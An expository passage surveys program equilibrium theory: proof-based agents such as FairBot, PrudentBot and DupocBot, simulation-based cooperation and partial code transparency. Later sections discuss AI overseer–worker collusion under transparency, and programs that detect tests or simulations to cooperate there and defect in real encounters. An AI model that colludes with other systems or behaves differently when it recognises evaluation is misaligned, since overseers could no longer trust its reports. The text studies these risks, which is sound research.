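The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to recognise opponents such as FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the added axiom, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

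The table below shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, using the payoffs of the running example.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

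Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this kind can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent treats the program itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates back, as CooperateBot does, so the program can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, it must also consider how the opponent treats a third program.

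Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a joke about a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, so in a sense it is cooperating, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Many things that fit the definition of CooperateBot are not agents with interests. The argument is weaker when a CooperateBot acts for a small firm that trusted the wrong partners, because the firm loses money.

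PrudentBot may also protect a population of cooperators. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 3 like everyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance, and DefectBots can then exploit them. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots, making it harder for DefectBots to survive.

No program can be the best reply to every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

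### Searches with a limit

FairBot, as defined so far, can't run on a computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch solved this problem in the 2016 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2019. The practical version, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), examines only proofs of up to k characters.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. It shows that a large enough limit does not bring the regress back, even though a proof about proofs could be longer than the proofs it describes. Let p(k) be a statement that mentions the limit k, such as "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The proof fits within the limit because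 it consists mostly of fixed text, and k takes little space to write (a trillion has only 13 digits).

Two DupocBots therefore cooperate if their limits on proof length are large enough. Critch extended this result to any two programs that follow a principle of fairness: a program must cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The allowed proof length must grow with the length of the opponent's code.

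CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof, within k characters, that the opponent will defect. Its behaviour can depend heavily on k. Against DefectBot with a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot finds no proof, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot because it cooperates by default and never exploits anyone. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. A proof that both CupodBots will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it.

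Critch and colleagues recommend that organisations adopt the DupocBot rule before they become more transparent. Under this rule, an organisation cooperates once it knows that the other side will. Two organisations might otherwise be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Greater transparency could then bring about the defection that each was prepared to punish.

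A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on a proof about the other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Some of these results still hold when programs cooperate only with some probability. Suppose two programs each cooperate with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with at least that probability. When q is at least one half and the limits are large, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

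Oesterheld showed that DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and a program that simulates its opponent all cooperate with one another despite their different designs, if PrudentBot's second condition allows for the simulating program's occasional random cooperation. None of them cooperates with CliqueBot. So two developers who want their agents to cooperate don't have to agree on a design, at least if both choose from this group.

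### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not work out what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Their argument for this depends on the proof system treating the two actions alike. In that case the programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is never exploited. If the proof system doesn't treat the actions alike, a statement about cooperation might have a proof just within the length limit, while the shortest proof of the matching statement about defection is slightly over it.

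*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by building a proof system with the necessary symmetry. The system adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

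The exchange turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, including the statement that each tries to prove. So DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects. If both searches succeeded, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have proved the false statement that CupodBot cooperates. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must fail. DupocBot therefore defects by default and earns 5, while CupodBot cooperates by default and earns 0. This holds for every limit k.

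The hardest part was making statements about programs change correctly when the two action symbols are swapped. A statement normally refers to a program by a code number, which the swap leaves unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead built each program's name from the action symbols, so that the swap turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot. The theorem applies to their proof system, and the argument doesn't carry over automatically to a system that treats the two actions differently.

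They also formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the main statements. Readers don't need to check all those lines, because the results depend only on Lean's core, an existing library of logic and ten definitions.

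This work exposed a mistake in the 2022 paper, in which Critch and colleagues stated that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement DIMCID tries to prove. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, whatever the opponent does. Specialists misjudged a program of half a dozen lines, so developers should be wary of predicting how longer ones will interact.

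### An open question about proof length

Some match-ups remain unsettled because they depend on proving that a search fails, which can take a longer proof than any the search examined. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. The program therefore defects. Proving that the search fails would also prove that the program defects, so it must take more than k characters. Otherwise, the search would have found the proof.

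The same difficulty arises when DupocBot plays a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. The program finds no such proof against DupocBot, so it cooperates. But to establish that the program will cooperate, DupocBot must prove within k characters that a search with the same limit fails. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot can prove this; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 5 while the other program cooperates.

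Duclaux and colleagues traced these cases to what they call the bounded consistency problem. For any length n, their system can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. It is not known whether the system can prove this in about n symbols. Logicians have shown that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero, but this bound is too far below n to settle the question.

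The answer affects whether PrudentBot works in practice. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited searches exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot if proofs of failure are short enough, and defects against both otherwise. DupocBot cooperates with its own copies in either case, because that cooperation depends on a search that succeeds.

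### Whether proofs can reach real AI systems

Barasz and colleagues did not present their programs as practical. They noted that the set-up assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that even the limited versions might need impossibly long computations. If a program tries every string of symbols in order, the work grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100 strings of 50 characters. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do instead of running them, because the searches would be impractical.

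Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If both DupocBots begin with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish almost at once. Real systems could borrow methods from existing proof software to try promising proofs first. This is a good answer for programs that resemble each other, but Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between fast verification and developers' freedom to write their agents as they like. The more closely developers have to coordinate on a standard form, the more the arrangement resembles CliqueBot's. In 2022 Critch's group posed the challenge of getting two DupocBots to cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. Better automated provers should reduce the computation these searches need.

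Large neural networks are a more serious obstacle. Cooper and colleagues object that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that people can't interpret. If a network ignores its opponent, a record of running it once would be a very long proof of what it does. But Löb's argument needs a proof that the network will cooperate if there is a proof that its partner will, and one run isn't enough to establish that. DupocBot's code contains this rule in one line, but a network's behaviour emerges from billions of numerical weights, and nobody currently knows how to derive such a rule from them.

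A DupocBot that meets an uninterpretable network will therefore usually defect, even if the network would have cooperated. This protects DupocBot from exploitation but loses the gains from cooperation. Critch and colleagues argue that it also has a benefit, because DupocBots reward opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify and so give developers a reason to build such agents. This incentive works only if agents that can verify each other are already common, because the first DupocBot among mostly opaque agents would mostly earn 1.

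Critch and colleagues also argue that formal proof may not be essential. Their argument assumes agents that can represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much effort they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, so similar results might hold for agents that never write a formal proof. This is plausible, but they have no theorem for such agents. FairBot's protection against exploitation also depends on never proving anything false, and a neural network's informal reasoning may be wrong.

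Duclaux and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to identify features that other agents could reason about. They have also begun to model agents that know only part of each other's code. Their main concern is collusion between an AI system and its overseer, where mutual cooperation represents a failure of oversight. In that setting, people benefit from the network opacity that prevents proofs, and better interpretability tools could make collusion easier if the systems had access to them.

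The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a favourable case because mutual cooperation is an obvious target for both players. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several attractive outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot would still have to settle on one, and that their theory does not show how. Two firms' agents might each be able to prove that the other will honour a deal and still disagree about how to divide the profit.

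To address the problem of opaque networks, Cooper and colleagues propose running the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. At each step, the program has a small chance of cooperating without looking any further, so the chain of simulations ends.

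## Theorems on programs that simulate each other

The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's code and copies its move. This works if only one player uses it, because the other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both use it, the two programs simulate each other forever.

### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running anything. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code against its own and copies the opponent's move. The program is called ε-grounded FairBot, after the FairBot that searches for proofs.

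When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chance of reaching at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, a chain has nine simulations on average and reaches 100 about once in 38,000 runs. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both real players cooperate and earn 3.

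To find out whether this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability q. It behaves the same way in a simulation, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q. The two real moves are independent, which makes the opponent's expected payoff

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = −(1 − ε)q² + (3 − 5ε)q + 1 + 4ε.

With ε = 0.1, the opponent gets 1.4 by never cooperating, about 2.4 by cooperating half the time and 3 by always cooperating. In general, if we plot the opponent's payoff against q, its probability of cooperating, the slope at q = 1 is 1 − 3ε. The curve bends downwards, so q = 1 is the best choice exactly when ε is at most 1/3. This is because an occasional defection raises the opponent's payoff by 2, while a simulation that shows a defection lowers it by 3. ε-grounded FairBot runs a simulation with probability 1 − ε, so cooperation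 requires 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2.

This is the condition for cooperating with tit for tat, δ ≥ 2/3, with δ = 1 − ε.

### Simulations as earlier rounds

When ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking, it matches tit for tat's first move, and when it copies a simulation, it matches tit for tat's reply to the previous round. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat averages 0.9 per expected round against an opponent that always defects, and the opponent averages 1.4. With ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot get the same 0.9 and 1.4. So ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike the original FairBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

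Oesterheld showed how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs, and proved that the programs share properties of the strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. The method works only for strategies that respond to the opponent's last move and nothing else. This excludes grim trigger, which needs the whole history, and win-stay lose-shift, which also needs the player's own last move.

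*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the link exact for a slightly different set-up. Two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of theirs, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that no simulation runs and the agents there must act without seeing one. Payoffs depend only on the real agents' moves.

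The deepest simulation is then like the first round of a repeated game, and reality is like the last. The two games have the same equilibria, even though only the last round counts toward the payoff in the simulation game and every round counts in the repeated game. To see why, let δ be the chance that the device runs another simulation. The chance of exactly k simulations is δᵏ(1 − δ). In the repeated game, the round with k rounds before it takes place with probability δᵏ, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so that round has a weight of δᵏ(1 − δ) in the average payoff. This weight equals the chance of exactly k simulations, so every pair of strategies has the same average payoff in both games.

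The folk theorem therefore carries over, including its unfair equilibria.

A single simulation would not be enough to sustain cooperation. Agents who had watched one would know that they were not in a simulation themselves and that nobody would respond to their move. Both would therefore defect, as in the last round of a repeated game of known length.

### Opponents with a different design

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot doesn't depend on matching text, and it can cooperate with programs of other designs. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a short argument that it cooperates with DupocBot. Let E be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot. If E has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, whether it copies or not. So if E has a proof, E is true. By Löb's theorem, E therefore has a proof. The note doesn't account for limits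 on proof length.

PrudentBot's test is harder to pass, because ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's relaxed version accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, so PrudentBot's developer has to allow for the rate at which the other program cooperates blindly. If one developer chooses θ = 0.95 and the other ε = 0.1, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.4, while its opponent gets 0.9.

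The permitted rate depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's note uses 4 instead of 5 as the reward for exploiting a cooperator, and its limit on ε is 2/3 instead of 1/3.

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld was unsure how bad this is. A clever opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third checks how programs treat the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the opponent's cooperation whenever the opponent had chosen the second program. But Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in a real tournament would not work, and thought that exploiting naive entries would mostly be worthwhile there.

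Oesterheld agreed with Filan that long chains of simulation are wasteful. A compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, might recognise two ε-grounded FairBots and determine, without running the chain, that they cooperate.

### Three players

Cooper and colleagues give a three-player example in which this approach fails. We can picture it as a game between a referee and two workers, B and C. Each worker can cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect and keep 8. The referee can do nothing, or fine one worker 3 and give the money to the other. If both workers cooperate and the referee does nothing, everyone gets 6. If only B defects and the referee does nothing, B gets 11 and the others get 3 each.

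B therefore gains 5 by defecting. C can make B lose 3 by defecting in return, and the referee can fine B another 3. Only both punishments together outweigh the gain, so the referee has to watch both workers.

Suppose each of three programs simulates both of the others unless it stops, which it does with probability ε. When ε is small, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. With ε = 0.1, the process halts with probability 1/9.

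Simulating one player at random halts, but the referee can't tell who defected first. Suppose B defects, C copies B, and ε is tiny. Half the time, the referee simulates B, sees the defection and fines B. The other half, it simulates C, sees C retaliating and fines C, and the money goes to B. The fines cancel out on average, so B gains 5 and loses only the 3 from C's retaliation. Cooper and colleagues show that changing how often the referee simulates each player doesn't help. In their three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, random simulation is enough, because defecting punishes everyone and it doesn't matter who defected first.

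Their solution gives every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number comes first in the list, the program makes its opening move. If not, it simulates all the players, including itself, on lists with one or more numbers removed from the front. With ε = 0.1 and a list that starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the real programs are in round three. A simulated program whose list starts at 0.35 is in round two, and one whose list starts at 0.04 is in round one. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process ends. The programs also have access to the full history, which lets the referee fine whoever defected first and allows strategies such as grim trigger.

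Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. If ε is small enough, the programs can achieve every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than its reservation value, with any number of players. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used a related method to ensure that programs halt when there are several players, in a setting where players also have private information.

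These more powerful programs take longer to run and require more coordination. For small ε, the tree contains so many simulations that the expected running time is infinite, even though the process halts with probability 1. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program can make the expected time finite by storing its results and reusing them. The players also have to agree on the source of random numbers and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer match an ordinary repeated game. The programs must also punish any player whose moves depend on private random numbers. The original two-player program requires none of this coordination, which would be difficult for developers who have never spoken.

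### What private randomness rules out

Without a shared list, each program simulates a different history, so two programs may disagree about whether a third has defected. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two hire a lawyer, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.

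Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and is written so that all the simulations of it run by any one program give the same result. Each of the other two then detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. They both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, the average is still about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 the first pirate gets under full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues proved that no other programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain it either, provided they don't punish by running forever.

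The workers and the referee can still cooperate without shared randomness if ε is below 1/6. In their game, each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, so two punishments lower B's payoff by the same average amount whether or not they happen together. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for all games of this kind. The difficulty arises in games where punishers have to act at the same moment.

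Some two-player agreements require a player to simulate the opponent more than once. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an investor can keep $3 or send it to a trustee, who receives $6 and can return $4 or nothing. A trustee who is greedy with a small probability x gains 4x on average. If the investor simulates the trustee once and keeps the money if the simulated trustee is greedy, the trustee loses only about 2x. Two independent simulations raise the loss to about 4x, just enough to make honesty the best choice. The investor can run both safely because the trustee's program doesn't simulate anyone.

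### Paying to simulate

The results so far assume that simulation is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice turns the offer down in every equilibrium.

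Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble and learn what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates with probability 5/6, otherwise trusting Bobble without simulating. At a 7% risk of defection, simulating saves Alice an expected $7,000, which is what it costs. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, since defecting gives it a one in six chance of $150,000. Alice gains $16,250 on average. The old equilibrium, in which Alice refuses, still exists.

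If the price falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time. Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs. So a low rate of inspection needn't mean that inspection is expensive.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. This result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their model assumes that the simulator makes the most profitable reply to what it sees, which in that game is always to defect. ε-grounded FairBot succeeds there because its code commits it to rewarding cooperation.

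Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and one of them would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business. This example assumes that the simulation can predict even random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies players who can randomise in ways that a simulation can't predict.

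### Programs that recognise a simulation

All these results assume that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. This holds in the formal models because nothing in the program's input reveals whether it is being simulated. A deployed agent might be able to detect a simulation by using a clock or an internet connection.

An opponent can exploit ε-grounded FairBot even if it recognises only a minority of simulations. Suppose the opponent recognises a simulation with probability d and never mistakes the real game for a simulation. It always cooperates when it recognises a simulation and otherwise defects occasionally. Simulations then reveal the opponent's willingness to defect only when it fails to recognise them, so the condition for cooperation becomes 3(1 − ε)(1 − d) ≥ 2. With ε = 0.1, the opponent gains by defecting if it recognises more than about 26% of simulations.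 With ε close to zero, this threshold rises only to a third. An opponent that recognises every simulation can defect in every real game and get 5.

The 2024 paper on joint simulation considers the objection that a capable agent could always find some experiment that exposes a simulation. This worry is more than theoretical, because some AI models recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that even if an agent can't detect simulations, its owner could also cheat by handing over fake source code or changing the real code after sharing it.

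## Models in which agents know only part of each other's code

Companies rarely show outsiders the full code of their AI systems, but an agent may still know something useful about its opponent. It might know how the opponent answered some questions it sent, or only that both run on models from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

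### Acting on a belief

Both players choose from a fixed library of programs. Each program receives a list of probabilities, one for each program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines this list from the opponent's actual program. If the list always assigns 100% to the actual program, the game is an ordinary program game. If the list is the same whatever the opponent submits, it reveals nothing, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

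A program receives a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. It works out which ones it would cooperate with if it knew it faced them, then adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total is at least a fixed level α, the caution parameter. For example, suppose DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, receives a list that gives a 50% probability to a copy of itself, 20% to CooperateBot and 30% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.7. DupocBot cooperates if α is 0.7 and defects if α is 0.8.

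DupocBot can't be exploited when it has full access to its opponent's code. With only partial access, a DupocBot with α = 0.7 can be exploited, because it cooperates and gets 0 if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot. More caution reduces this risk, but it also makes DupocBot defect against good partners that it can't tell apart from bad ones.

### Changes the other player can't see

Some kinds of information don't help agents cooperate. Suppose the two firms whose agents test each other's software can each confirm which model the other's agent runs on, but can't see that agent's instructions. Either firm can then tell its agent to hand in token reports without changing anything the other firm sees. The other agent therefore behaves the same way, and the firm that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, just as it would if it had revealed nothing.

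Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither picks its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

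If an agent sees only how its partner behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, the partner's developer can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. More tests of the same kind won't help if the program can tell them from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise when someone is testing them.

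The theorem gives a condition under which partial information is useless. When the condition fails, agents may still defect, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a small library to find out what happens in between.

### Eight programs that read each other in full

The library has eight programs. Four are familiar: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others simulate the opponent against simple programs:

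- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does to CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot, so it exploits programs that cooperate with a defector.
- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.

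The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. This is a milder dilemma than the running example, where a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. The players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate with probability 11/18. DupocBot is the only program essential to full cooperation, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

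Duclaux and colleagues then ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations, and all of them reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, the final population contained DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which all earn the same when only these three remain. DupocBot protects the other two from invasion. DefectBot can invade a population of only CooperateBots, and OBot can invade one of only TitForTatBots, but no program in the library earns more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

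These results depend somewhat on which programs are in the library. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everything except DupocBot. That program gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 and DupocBot a payoff of 0. With the two programs added, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. It returned to 100% with two more proof-searching programs, including CIMCIC. The results also assume an answer to the open question of proof length, which affects DupocBot's matches against DBot and EBot. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. Cooperation is therefore fairly robust here, though all these libraries contain DupocBot, and random starting populations rarely have almost none of it.

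### A sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues used two families of beliefs to model partial transparency. In the behavioural family, a candidate program gets more probability if it acts like the true opponent against more of the eight programs. In the syntactic family, it gets more if fewer edits would turn its code into the opponent's.

The transparency level t, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that drawing one name from the list, according to its probabilities, would remove on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

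In the behavioural family with α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and all the simulated populations end up cooperating fully. The table shows the lowest t, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
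| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Every simulated population cooperated fully when transparency was at or above the threshold. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural family. In those ranges, populations cycled without settling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

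The jump is sharp partly because all the programs in a run share the same α and follow the same all-or-nothing rule. Average cooperation across the six levels of caution in the table rises in six separate steps. A real population with many levels of caution would probably change more gradually.

The exact thresholds are also weak evidence of how much information agents need in general. In both families, the true opponent has the highest probability on the list whenever t is above zero, so a program that picked the largest number could identify its opponent almost anywhere in the table's range. The thresholds therefore depend on how these eight programs use their information, and they also depend on the assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for cautious programs it also appears in some ranges at low transparency,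 with gaps in between.

### Why more cooperation could be bad news

Duclaux and colleagues read the result as a warning about collusion between AI systems meant to check each other. Each system may be tempted to report the other, but both would do better by their own goals if neither did, so mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of oversight schemes should control how much the systems can learn about one another.

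The advice makes sense even if the thresholds don't carry over, because the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't depend on the library. If neither system can foresee being reported by the other, neither can make its silence conditional on the other's silence. Repeated encounters could still support collusion, since the systems could punish a report afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on leading language models, but their experiments cover only small programs.

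Withholding code may not be enough either. If a developer uses two copies of one model as overseer and worker, each can learn a lot about the other by considering what it would do in the other's place.

### Seeing only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies programs whose only input is a number measuring how different the two programs are. One reason for this approach is that a neural network can't easily take another network of the same size as its input. A trusted third party might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they share a code base.

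In the main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold for its program. Each program then receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The program cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than its own threshold.

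If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A's program cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. B's program cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. A gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever B does, so its average payoff changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. A does better by staying at 1, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

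The same score doesn't support full cooperation under the running payoffs, where exploiting a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4. A can raise its average from 3 to 3.08 by lowering its threshold to 0.9. In the most cooperative equilibrium, both players choose a threshold of 2/3, cooperate two thirds of the time and average about 2.56.

Players can do better with a different score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved another folk theorem, which shows that with a suitable score the players can reach any outcome that gives each at least its reservation value. The proof uses a score of 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. This is much like CliqueBot, except that whoever supplies the score compares the programs. If the score is always the same, only the base game's equilibria remain, as one would expect from the theorem on undetectable deviations.

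The folk theorem again allows unfair outcomes, but a more natural score can exclude them. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any equilibrium that the players can't jointly improve on by switching to another gives both the same payoff. The score must treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and reveal little when the programs are very different. Each action must also add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The result holds roughly because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

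This is an advantage over full access to code, which leaves the players with many equilibria to choose from. But the payoffs in the running example don't meet the last condition, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

Random errors damage cooperation less than manipulation does. If the errors in the main example double in size, the players can double their thresholds and cooperate as before. Errors with no upper limit rule out full cooperation, but partial cooperation can survive. If one player can manipulate the other into seeing a perfect match half the time, lowering its own threshold reduces the other program's future cooperation by only half as much. The payoff from mutual cooperation must then be at least 4 instead of 2 for the equilibrium to hold, assuming the payoff from exploiting a cooperator is always 1 higher.

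Philosophers have long disagreed about whether you should cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Some say you should cooperate because the copy will do whatever you do. Others say you should defect because your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question by asking which program each developer should submit. Changing the program does cause the score to change, so ordinary game theory applies.

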